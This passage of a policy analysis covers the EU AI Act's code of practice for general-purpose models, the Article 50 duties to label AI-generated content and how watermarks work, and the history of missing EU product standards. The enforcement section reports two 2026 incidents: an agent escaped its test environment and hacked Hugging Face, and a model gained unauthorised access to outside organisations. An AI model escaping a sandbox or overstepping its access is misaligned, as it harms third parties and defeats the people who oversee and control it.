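Measure 4.1, on acceptable risk, leaves a lot for the company to decide. The company must define risk tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company adds a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards, and explains why the result keeps the risk acceptable.

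The measure doesn't specify the tiers or the size of the margin. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and test them on the same 100 simulated cyberattacks. Company A sets its dangerous tier at 60 successful attacks and subtracts a margin of 10, so it will act at 50. Company B sets the tier at 50 with the same margin, so it will act at 40. Both models succeed in 45 attacks. Company A can release its model without further safeguards, while company B has to add some and assess its model again, even though both may have followed the code.

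The companies' freedom is limited because the tiers and the margin must be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The AI Office receives each company's reasoning and could tell company A that its tier is too high. By contrast, an auditor under ISO/IEC 42001 normally accepts the company's own criteria.

That check works only if the AI Office has people who can judge such an argument. The chairs and vice-chairs raised this problem in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web version of the text. They wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 implementing the AI Act overall, with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts. They cited the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as a model because it had recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google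 DeepMind, though it had no regulation to enforce.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold open. In 2025 nobody knew which score on which test meant a model was dangerous, and models were improving so quickly that a fixed test could soon have become too easy. But an open threshold means that the company with the most to gain from a release also makes the first decision about whether the model is safe enough.

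### Too weak or too demanding?

The experts changed the text considerably before the final version. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* focused on clarifying the commitments, adding essential details and adjusting the burden to the risk. But the law firm Paul, Weiss found that the final version gave less detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. The firm thought the Commission might be hoping that companies would settle the details among themselves, and saw a lack of clarity until they did.

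The list of risks that companies must assess also became shorter. Large-scale discrimination was on it in the first draft, but in the final text it is only an example for companies to consider.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued in 2025 that large technology companies had weakened the code, helped by workshops that gave model providers privileged access to the drafters. The workshops took place and some of the changes suited the companies, but that is not enough to show that lobbying caused the changes. Another plausible explanation for the change on discrimination is that the AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. The chairs and vice-chairs referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without saying which changes they meant.

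Meta made the opposite complaint. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta had a point about some of the measures. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, but it does not require them to hire outside evaluators or promote a healthy risk culture. But the article is so general that any useful guide has to add to it, and a company that dislikes the additions can comply in another way.

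Both complaints can be partly right. CSET judged that the safety chapter set a minimum standard well above industry practice at the time. The experts could demand more than companies already did and still leave out much of the detail on how to do it.

The companies could also refuse to sign the code, a form of influence that they lack in a standards committee. They did not write or vote on the text, but the code would have achieved little if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused, so the experts had to write something that the leading companies would accept.

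### Who signed, and what the others must show

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Euronews. The Commission updates its page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as signatures arrive. The page now lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code and one, Elon Musk's xAI, that has signed only part. At least four of the original companies are therefore no longer listed. The Commission gives no reason, but any company can withdraw at any time.

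The number of signatures is a poor guide to the safety chapter, which the chairs and vice-chairs wrote on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would have models with systemic risk. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold of 10^25 calculations within a few years. Unless the Commission then raised the threshold or found a better test, the chapter would apply to many companies it was not designed for.

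The leading American developers except Meta have signed the safety chapter. xAI announced that it would sign only this chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

Companies that do not sign the code have the same legal duties as those that do. They must tell the AI Office how they comply and explain why their measures are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares its own measures with those in the code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because it knows less about how they comply.

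Bertuzzi reported that the United States government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That is an exaggeration, since Meta refused and may still sell its models in Europe. But the gap analysis makes the code less voluntary than it looks, because a company that rejects the code may still have to explain every point on which it differs. Companies are therefore compared with the code whether or not they sign it.

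### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could only encourage companies to comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists requesting information, demanding access to models and ordering recalls among the Commission's enforcement measures. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

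The AI Office has also opened a reporting tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to EUbusiness. The chairs and vice-chairs had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel when they published the code.

Two incidents in summer 2026 gave the Commission an early test. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

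Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the requests in October without naming the companies. She said the first had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. These requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the AI Office asked whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape.

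Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

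The code partly supports the Commission's argument. Both companies signed it in full, and signatories accept that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. They also promise to keep models in isolated environments called sandboxes, but that measure is meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, not from attacking someone else's. More importantly, the code is voluntary and cannot extend the reach of the law. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the code.

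The Commission has a stronger case if the duty to assess a model's risks before release includes the risks of testing it. A company can hardly judge whether it can control a model without checking whether the model stays inside its test environment. The argument would be weaker for an experimental model that the company never intended to sell. An investigation could also examine whether the companies reported the breaches within the five days the code allows.

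The incidents are among the few pieces of public evidence on whether the code makes models safer. Two leading companies signed it and still lost control of agents during tests, but it is unclear from this whether such failures would have been more common without the code. Outsiders will find that hard to judge because companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

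### A code compared with a standard

The code and EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk systems, are the first finished products of the two methods.

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About nine months | About three years for EN 18286, six years on average |
| Authors | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | Experts appointed by national standards bodies, which vote on the text |
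| Detail | Mostly procedures, with thresholds left to the company | Should include test methods and verifiable criteria where applicable |
| Legal effect | Helps to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |
| Revision | Review at least every two years | New edition by the committee, then a new citation |
| Access | Free | For sale |

The code was faster partly because the experts had less to agree on. They did not have to settle how much risk is too much, the kind of question that has delayed JTC 21's work on datasets and bias. They also did not need a vote of national bodies. The safety chapter lists its authors on its first page, whereas the public still cannot see who employs the experts in JTC 21.

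Revising the code should also be easier, but when the AI Office updates it, the office has to invite the signatories to sign again, and a company that dislikes the new version can decline. A company can also ignore a new edition of a standard, but it loses its presumption of conformity once the Commission withdraws the old edition. The chairs and vice-chairs wanted regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but it is hard to see how such an update could bind a company that has not agreed to it.

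A harmonised standard for general-purpose models is still a long way off. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) described the code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies developed the technical standards. But according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any by October 2026, and it presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards.

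Even if the Commission requested standards in early 2027 and the standards bodies met its new four-year target, the standards would not arrive until about 2031. Waiting has some advantages, because methods for testing advanced models are still changing and JTC 21 has too few experts even for its existing work. But waiting also means that companies will keep setting their own thresholds for several more years, and the AI Office will have to challenge those thresholds one company at a time.

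## The duty to label AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and to mark or label much of what AI systems produce. It took effect without a harmonised standard on 2 August 2026, the date the high-risk rules were originally due to start. No European standard for marking was due to follow, because none of the ten subjects in the Commission's standardisation request covers marking.

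Legislators allowed one short transition period, which gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. Providers of newer systems had to add them from the first day of sale.

### Why legislators kept the August date

Recital 38 of the Digital Omnibus on AI says that providers needed the four months to adapt "without disrupting the market". It does not mention late standards or missing authorities, the legislators' main reasons for giving providers of hiring tools 16 more months. The legislators never explained why a missing standard justified a delay for hiring tools but not for labelling.

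Marking is a smaller job because the provider of an image generator has to add a mark to each picture and offer a way to detect it, with no conformity assessment before sale. Article 50 also allows for immature technology, since marks must meet its requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account costs and the state of the art. Companies already had a finished code of practice on marking when Parliament voted on the amendment on 16 June, as it had been published six days earlier.

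National authorities enforce much of Article 50, but most member states had not finished designating theirs by mid-June. This delay matters less for the largest AI companies, because the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as EUbusiness reported.

The transition was also stricter than the grace period for high-risk systems, which can exempt an unchanged hiring tool from the high-risk rules indefinitely, but not from Article 50. A chatbot that interviews job applicants could therefore be exempt from the rules on bias testing for years, but its provider must already ensure that applicants know they are talking to a machine.

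### Who has to do what

Article 50 contains four duties, two for providers and two for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work.

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or other interactive system | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | It is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
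| Deployer of a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Tell the people exposed to it | Uses that the law permits for fighting crime |
| Deployer that produces deepfakes, or publishes AI text to inform the public | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | Text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility |

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If an advertising agency generates a video of a celebrity, the company behind the video generator must embed a hidden mark, and the agency must add a label that viewers can see. Article 50 places no duty on the social media platform that shows the video, or on a private person who makes a similar video for fun. Companies that break the rules risk fines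 of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

The law says that marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define the four words roughly as follows:

- **Effective:** a detector can find the mark, and people can use the result to recognise AI content.
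- **Reliable:** the detector can tell the system's output from other content under normal conditions.
- **Robust:** it can still do so after common changes, such as cropping, and after deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperable:** detection works across different companies' systems, whichever marking technique each of them uses.

These definitions contain no numbers, but error rates matter a great deal in practice. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human writing would flag 200 out of 20,000 essays that students wrote themselves. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2024 for not releasing a text watermark it had built.

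### How marks work and how they fail

**Metadata** is information stored in a file alongside the content, such as the date of a photograph. The best-known specification for AI content is Content Credentials, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and supported by AI developers, news organisations and social media platforms. The software that creates an image attaches a record of how the image was made and signs the record cryptographically, so any later change to the record can be detected.

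*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that anyone can remove the whole record. A screenshot does not copy it, and platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads. A missing record proves little, because most genuine photographs do not have one either.

Watermarks are part of the content itself. An image watermark changes the pixels in a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see, so it can survive a screenshot. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports more than 99 percent robustness to common edits for Google's image watermark, but states that no watermark is safe from a determined attacker with full access to the system.

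Text is harder to mark. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes the usual method. A secret key selects some of the words a model could acceptably use next, and the model is made slightly more likely to use them. A detector with the same key counts how often the selected words appear.

Rewording can make a watermark hard to detect. In a simplified example, the key favours half of the possible words at each step, so 200 words of ordinary text will contain about 100 favoured words by chance. A watermarked text might contain 130, a count that ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. If someone then replaces 120 of the 200 words, the expected count falls to about 112. Roughly one ordinary text in 20 would score that high, so the count is now only weak evidence of a watermark.

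**Logging and fingerprinting** identify AI-generated content by comparing it with the provider's records, so the content carries no mark that someone could remove. With logging, the provider keeps a copy of each output, usually text. With fingerprinting, it stores a condensed description of an image or recording, which it can match even after some editing. Checking content requires access to these records, which grow with every output and can threaten users' privacy. A thorough rewrite can still prevent a match.

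### The code of practice and the guidelines

Because each technique fails in a different way, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) combines them. Independent experts drafted it in two groups, one for providers and one for deployers. They published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the final text appeared on 10 June, 53 days before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board then assessed it as adequate. Like the code for general-purpose models, it gives no presumption of conformity.

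Providers that sign must normally mark images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there, and texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) need no mark. Providers may also use logging and fingerprinting, but these are not enough on their own.

Signatories must also offer a detector, generally free of charge. They may restrict the plain-text detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. Schools and universities can qualify too, but an employer who suspects that a chatbot wrote a cover letter may not have access to it.

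Deployers that sign must put a visible label containing the letters "AI" on deepfakes by the time someone first sees them. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer or a similar signal. The Commission offers a free icon, and people it tested the icon on in several member states found it clearer with a word such as "modified" beside it.

The guidelines arrived later than the code. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, which left companies 13 days to study the final text before the duties began. It put off formal adoption until translations were ready, and the guidelines were not applicable until then, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The delay in adoption probably made little legal difference, because the guidelines are not binding.

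About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 had signed the section for deployers. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta also signed as a provider, although it had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Amazon, xAI and the image generator Midjourney are not on the list. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari and several Greek news sites, but together they are a tiny fraction of the organisations that publish AI content.

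### What fills the place of a standard

The experts wrote that interoperability standards "are yet to be developed, except for digitally signed metadata". Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors. They could, for example, build a shared detector or add readable information to the content showing which detector to use. Until they do, someone checking a suspicious image may have to try each company's tool in turn.

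There is no agreed test either. The code calls for low error rates without giving a figure, and signatories may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. One company could report that its detector finds 95 percent of marks after light compression, and another could report the same figure after heavy cropping, even though the second company's watermark would probably be much stronger. Authorities can review the tests, but they have no common measure to judge them by.

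C2PA, an industry specification, serves as the de facto standard for metadata. The code does not name it, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, reads the code's metadata provisions as referring to C2PA and a related specification. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) likewise concludes that Article 50 points in practice to C2PA and to a draft international standard, ISO 22144.

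C2PA can update its specification quickly. It issued version 2.2 in May 2025 and had reached version 2.4 by April 2026, while JTC 21 was still drafting most of its standards. But national standards bodies did not vote on the specification, and the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal. A provider that follows it fully must therefore still be ready to show that its marking satisfies Article 50.

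### How much content is marked and labelled

Marking of AI-generated content was patchy before it became compulsory. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38 percent and adequate deepfake labelling in 8 percent. Invisible watermarks were rarer still. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports only three companies known to have deployed them as of September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon.

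The new duty seems to have changed at least one large developer's behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark all the text it generates, using a method based on Google's SynthID-Text. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many objected that the watermark would make the code Claude writes worse.

Nemecek and colleagues could not test Claude because no public detector existed, so they applied the open-source version of SynthID-Text to two freely downloadable models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random starting value did. On code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other. However, the detector did little better than chance on code, where a model has few alternative words to choose from. The Commission's guidelines exclude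 source code from the marking duty, so the law does not require Anthropic to watermark code, where its watermark is least useful.

A hidden mark helps the public only if someone reads it, and most people depend on social media platforms to do that. Three groups have measured how often platforms label AI content. In June 2025 the non-profit AI Forensics looked at top search results for common hashtags. Indicator, a publication about online deception, uploaded content made with Google, Meta and OpenAI models in a test published in 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, which also summarises the other two. They uploaded content from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, collected 10,722 public posts, and had experts examine 500 of them.

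| Test | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| AI Forensics: AI posts in search results | About half on TikTok, under a quarter on Instagram |
| Indicator: uploaded AI content | About 50% on YouTube, a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues: uploads carrying standard marks | 61% across four platforms |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues: deepfakes that experts identified in public posts | 33% |

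The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabelled ones were not obscure. The 33 percent figure probably makes the platforms look slightly worse than they are, because the researchers also counted realistic fakes made without AI, for example with ordinary editing software, which no AI provider would have marked.

The figures do not show whether Article 50 improved labelling. The studies used different tools, platforms and samples, and the latest audit appeared in September, when older systems did not yet have to mark their output. Researchers have had no time to measure what changed after 2 December.

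### Would a standard have helped?

The upload test suggests that a marking standard would have solved only part of the problem. Every file in the test carried standard provenance signals, yet the platforms left 39 percent of the files unlabelled and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. The labelling failed at the platforms, and Article 50 places no duty on them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling as one possible measure, but does not make it compulsory.

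A standard would help more with watermarks, where each company now designs its own mark, detector and tests. Nemecek and colleagues regard the lack of outside verification as the real failure of governance. Anthropic, for example, says its watermark cannot identify users. But it could if the company gave each customer a different key, and nobody outside the company can check whether it does. The researchers call for measures including accredited audits and a shared test protocol.

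Waiting for that standard would still have given companies less reason to start. Starting early is also less risky with labeling than with hiring tools, because a provider can replace a weak watermark in a software update, while a developer that collected the wrong training data may have to start over.

The main danger of starting early is false reassurance. Some of the user studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues reviewed found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that has no label. If so, a platform that labels 61 percent of AI uploads could make the other 39 percent more convincing.

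## Electrical equipment, protective equipment and construction products since 1989

In 1992, seven years after adopting the New Approach, European legislators were already extending deadlines because standards were missing. In two cases they let manufacturers follow the old national rules for a few more years. The construction products law fared much worse. It depended so heavily on standards that it did little for most products until the early 2000s, and the Commission later refused most of the new and revised standards it received.

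### Two extensions in the 1990s

Electromagnetic compatibility is the ability of electrical devices to work near each other without interference. A drill, for example, should not disrupt a radio in the next room. The European Communities' *Council Directive 89/336/EEC* (1989) required almost all electrical and electronic equipment to limit the interference it caused and to withstand interference from other equipment. The directive applied from 1 January 1992.

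The Council had allowed for missing standards. A manufacturer with no standard to follow could compile a technical file that included a report or certificate from a "competent body", an outside organisation with the necessary expertise. This was stricter than the AI Act, under which a missing standard triggers an outside check for biometric systems but not for hiring tools. Equipment without a standard could also stay under the old national rules until the end of 1992.

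One year turned out to be too short. The Commission proposed an extension in May 1991, and the European Parliament approved it with three amendments in March 1992, according to *Electromagnetic compatibility*, a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The Council adopted it as *Council Directive 92/31/EEC* (1992) on 28 April, almost four months after the original directive had started to apply. The Council explained in the recitals that the harmonised standards needed for uniform application would not be available in time, and that manufacturers needed time to sell their stock.

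Until the end of 1995, member states had to accept any equipment that met their national rules in force on 30 June 1992, whether or not a harmonised standard existed for it. In 1994, a washing machine maker could therefore sell in Germany under the old German rules, or meet the directive and sell throughout the Community.

Something similar happened with protective equipment, such as breathing masks and safety harnesses. When the Council adopted *Council Directive 89/686/EEC* (1989), it expected that "very numerous" standards would be needed and that finishing them by the end of 1992 would take a great deal of work. An approved inspection body had to examine a model of each product before mass production began, except for the simplest products, such as gardening gloves and sunglasses. If there was no harmonised standard, the inspectors first had to judge whether the manufacturer's own specifications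 met the basic safety requirements, and then test the model against those specifications.

The Council again let national rules continue until the end of 1992 for products without a standard. It again had to extend the period, in *Council Directive 93/95/EEC* (1993), because some standards were still missing and the new system of checks and certification was not "sufficiently advanced". The inspection bodies that could have made up for the missing standards were apparently not ready either.

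| | Electrical equipment | Protective equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive applied from | 1 January 1992 | 1 July 1992 |
| First transition ended | 31 December 1992 | 31 December 1992 |
| Council adopted the extension | 28 April 1992 | 29 October 1993 |
| National rules allowed until | 31 December 1995 | 30 June 1995 |

The extension for protective equipment came ten months after the first transition ended. During those months, a new breathing mask without a harmonised standard formally had to pass the full European examination. It is unclear how strictly national authorities enforced this.

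In both cases, national authorities continued to decide what counted as compliance, so the delay mainly held back trade between member states. The 2026 postponement of the AI rules was riskier in this respect, because most countries had no detailed rules for high-risk AI, only general laws such as those on data protection and discrimination.

But the old rules did not protect everyone equally. The Council said that national rules on protective equipment were often very detailed, but that only some member states had binding limits on electrical interference. In the others, the extension may have let manufacturers go without any limits until 1996. Nobody seems to have measured whether either extension led to more accidents or more interference.

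The Council did see a danger in one product, motorcycle helmets. Without standards, the protective equipment directive might no longer ensure adequate protection in an accident, so the Council removed helmets from it until it could introduce specific requirements for them. The directive required its strictest checks for helmets and some other products, including an outside examination of each model. The Council evidently did not trust that examination to keep helmets safe when the inspectors had no standard to work from.

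### Why the construction directive could not work without standards

The Council adopted its construction products directive (89/106/EEC) in December 1988 and gave member states until 27 June 1991 to put it into national law. On that day, the British minister Sir George Young told Parliament that the United Kingdom would be several months late (Hansard, 1991). Belgium took much longer, and the Commission brought it before the Court of Justice of the European Union in July 1996.

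Transposing the directive achieved little by itself. Under most New Approach laws, a manufacturer without a standard can show directly that its product meets the essential requirements. Manufacturers of construction products could not do this, because the directive's six essential requirements, including safety in case of fire, applied to buildings and other works. A brick cannot meet the fire requirement alone, because a wall's safety in a fire depends on how the architect and builder use the brick.

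Somebody therefore had to work out which properties of a brick matter for fire safety in a building, and decide how to test them. The Commission began this work with a series of "interpretative documents" published in 1994, according to Harlow Consulting's *Evolution of the Construction Product Regulatory Landscape* (2024), a study for the British product safety regulator. The harmonised standards were supposed to complete it.

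Without a standard, most manufacturers could not use CE marking, the label that lets a product circulate freely in the EU. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008), which accompanied a proposal to replace the directive, confirmed that they could not obtain the mark by referring directly to the essential requirements or the interpretative documents.

The main alternative was a European Technical Approval, an individual assessment for innovative products. This route also opened slowly, because the Commission adopted the common procedural rules for approvals only in January 1994 (European Commission, *EU Acquis on Construction Products under DG ENTR/G-5*, 2025). Writing a guideline for one type of product cost several hundred thousand euros, and a manufacturer often paid tens of thousands for its own approval. The directive also provided for a list of recognised national specifications,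 but the Commission's 2008 description of the system mentions only standards and approvals, so the list was probably of little use.

The history of EN 13242 shows how the time was spent. This standard covers aggregates, the crushed stone and gravel that builders put under floors and roads. The dates come from *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union that later changed how the Commission treats standards.

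| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Council adopts the directive | December 1988 | |
| Commission requests the standard | July 1998 | 9 years 6 months |
| CEN approves the standard | September 2002 | 4 years 2 months |
| Commission cites the standard | March 2003 | 6 months |

In 2008, the European Commission blamed the slow progress on "substantial delays" at CEN, CENELEC and the bodies that issued approvals. Those delays can explain at most a third of the 14-year wait for EN 13242, because two-thirds of that time had passed before the Commission requested the standard. Standards for aggregates were not unusually late, although aggregates may have been a low priority. Harlow Consulting noted that most of the 444 harmonised standards for construction products first came into use between 2002 and 2009.

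### National rules and national marks

While they waited for European standards, member states kept using their own product specifications, tests and quality marks. A window manufacturer that wanted to sell in five countries might need five sets of tests. As with electrical equipment, the delay mainly hindered trade. Member states remained fully responsible for building safety, so fire protection in a Danish school never depended on whether a European standard was ready.

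The national marks remained in use long after the standards arrived. Many builders and insurers did not trust CE marking, partly because authorities seldom checked it. The European Commission reported in 2008 that manufacturers often paid several thousand euros for a national mark as well. Finland, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom did not make CE marking compulsory. Cross-border trade in 13 groups of products still grew from 21 percent of consumption in 1995 to 28 percent in 2005, but the Commission considered the economic data it had collected "vague and unreliable".

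In 2011, the EU replaced the directive with the Construction Products Regulation, which applied fully from July 2013. It went further than other product laws by making harmonised standards compulsory. If a standard covers a product, the manufacturer must test it by the standard's methods and publish the results in a declaration of performance. The declaration helps an architect compare two insulation boards, but national building rules still largely determine how good a board must be.

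If there is no standard, the Regulation does not apply unless the manufacturer chooses to seek an individual European assessment. A missing standard therefore has a much greater effect than under the AI Act, where the essential requirements still apply. According to Harlow Consulting, a radiator connected to a central heating system falls under the Regulation, while a free-standing electric radiator does not, because only the first has a harmonised standard.

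Estimates of how many products this leaves out differ widely. In 2016 the Commission estimated that standards covered 75 to 80 percent of construction products. An independent review for the British government, which relied on anecdotal sources, put the figure at a third of the products sold in the United Kingdom, with 20,000 to 30,000 left unregulated. The figures cover different markets, and neither seems to come from a full count.

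### The James Elliott judgment

In 2005, an Irish contractor, James Elliott Construction, agreed to build a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. It laid the floors on 225 millimetres of compacted stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. After the work was finished, cracks spread through the floors and ceilings until nobody could use the building, and the contractor spent about €1.5 million on repairs. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make the stone expand when it gets damp, known as "pyrite heave" (Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014)).

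The contractor sued in 2008. Three years later, the Irish High Court found that the stone did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, particularly in its sulphur content, and that Irish Asphalt had broken its contract. Irish Asphalt appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard that a private organisation had written.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could, because a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law". The Court reasoned that once the Commission has cited a standard, products that meet it benefit from a presumption of conformity and can circulate throughout the EU. The text of the standard therefore determines whether a manufacturer has that right. Although CEN is a private body, the Commission "initiated, managed and monitored" its work and decided whether to cite the result.

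The Court also limited what this meant for the contractor's claim, holding that EN 13242 did not bind the Irish courts on how or when the stone had to be tested. Irish Asphalt's case depended partly on whether only the standard's sulphur test, carried out when the stone was supplied, could prove a breach. The courts could rely on other tests, including later ones on stone from under the finished floors.

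The case also shows that a finished standard can fail to prevent harm. The Commission had cited EN 13242 two years before the contractor started work, but unsuitable stone still ended up under the building, and the contractor discovered the problem from the cracks. The standard called for a sulphur test only "when required", depending on the stone's use and origin.

The judgment meant that the Commission had to be sure of a standard's content before citing it, because the standard would be part of EU law and the Commission would be responsible for supervising it. In a 2018 communication, which Harlow Consulting quotes, the Commission accepted an "obligation to follow the development process of harmonised standards thoroughly". It would check the technical content and whether the drafting had been open to all interested groups. The Commission has taken the same approach to the AI drafts, and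 its close review contributed to their delay.

### The citation backlog

Between July 2013 and January 2019, CEN and CENELEC sent the Commission 218 new or revised standards for construction products. The Commission cited 76 of them and rejected 142, mostly because they did not conform to the Construction Products Regulation. Only 12 of the 76 were completely new.

Manufacturers have to use the cited version of a standard even if CEN has replaced it. Suppose that in 2017 CEN revises a 2005 standard for insulation boards to include a better fire test, and the Commission rejects the revision. A manufacturer must still use the 2005 test for its declaration. If its customers want results from the new test, it has to pay for both. Harlow Consulting found that many manufacturers were unsure which version to use and felt it should be the newer one.

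In March 2021, Christian Doleschal, the MEP responsible for the European Parliament's report on the Regulation, called this a "broken system" that had registered no harmonised standards since December 2018. He traced the problem to the *James Elliott* judgment, according to Agence Europe's *Convergence of views between MEPs and European Commission on need to revise*. The European Commission's list of cited construction standards includes one decision from March 2019 and, as of July 2026, apparently none after it. If the list is complete, the Commission cited no new construction standards under the 2011 Regulation for more than seven years.

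The yearly figures only partly support the judgment as an explanation, because the Commission had been rejecting most standards well before the judgment came in late October 2016.

| Year | Construction standards the Commission did not cite |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 67% |
| 2015 | 67% |
| 2016 | 31% |
| 2017 | 80% |
| 2018 | 71% |

The jump in rejections in 2017 suggests that the judgment tightened a process that was already strict, but 2016 may have been an unusually good year. Rejections in 2017 and 2018 were only somewhat higher than in 2014 and 2015. Harlow Consulting, which reviewed the literature and interviewed 42 people and organisations, found very little evidence that the judgment had lengthened delays.

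In a report on the whole standards system, the Commission gave a positive assessment to fewer than 28 percent of the drafts it received and blamed their poor alignment with EU policy. It wanted more investment in the technical committees that write standards. This explanation is partly convincing, because the problem affected many sectors, not just construction. But a rejection rate of two-thirds or more in four of the five years from 2014 to 2018 also suggests that the Commission did not make its requirements for construction standards clear enough at the start.

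The standards bodies made a related complaint in 2016. CEN and CENELEC can question a standardisation request before they accept it, but the Commission had no deadline for answering, and the two bodies called the process "not sufficiently transparent". They suggested a limit of four to six months for agreeing on a revised request. The limit would have shortened the early stages, but the lack of one does not explain why so many finished drafts failed.

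The design of the 2011 Regulation is probably a better explanation. It made standards compulsory, so an error in one would bind every manufacturer, and the Commission had good reason to check each text closely. Some revisions also needed a separate legal act. For example, when CEN revised its standard for clay roof tiles, the Commission had to adopt new classes of frost resistance before it could cite the standard.

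Old requests made the problem worse. The Commission's 1998 request for standards on aggregates told committees to submit any additional property for separate analysis. Committees could easily go beyond a request made years earlier if they updated a standard for new materials or environmental concerns, but would produce an outdated text if they kept to it.

Across all sectors, the Commission reduced the median time between a standard's delivery and its citation from 292 days in 2019 to 108 in 2021. These figures exclude rejected standards. Construction seems to have contributed nothing to the improvement, since the last citation of a construction standard on the Commission's list was in March 2019.

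### Little evidence on safety

Nobody seems to have measured whether the missing and outdated standards made buildings less safe. The Commission's 2008 assessment concentrated on trade, prices and administrative costs, and its later evaluation counted standards. The effect on safety would be hard to measure, because a building can fail through bad design or workmanship as well as a bad product, and the fault may take many years to appear.

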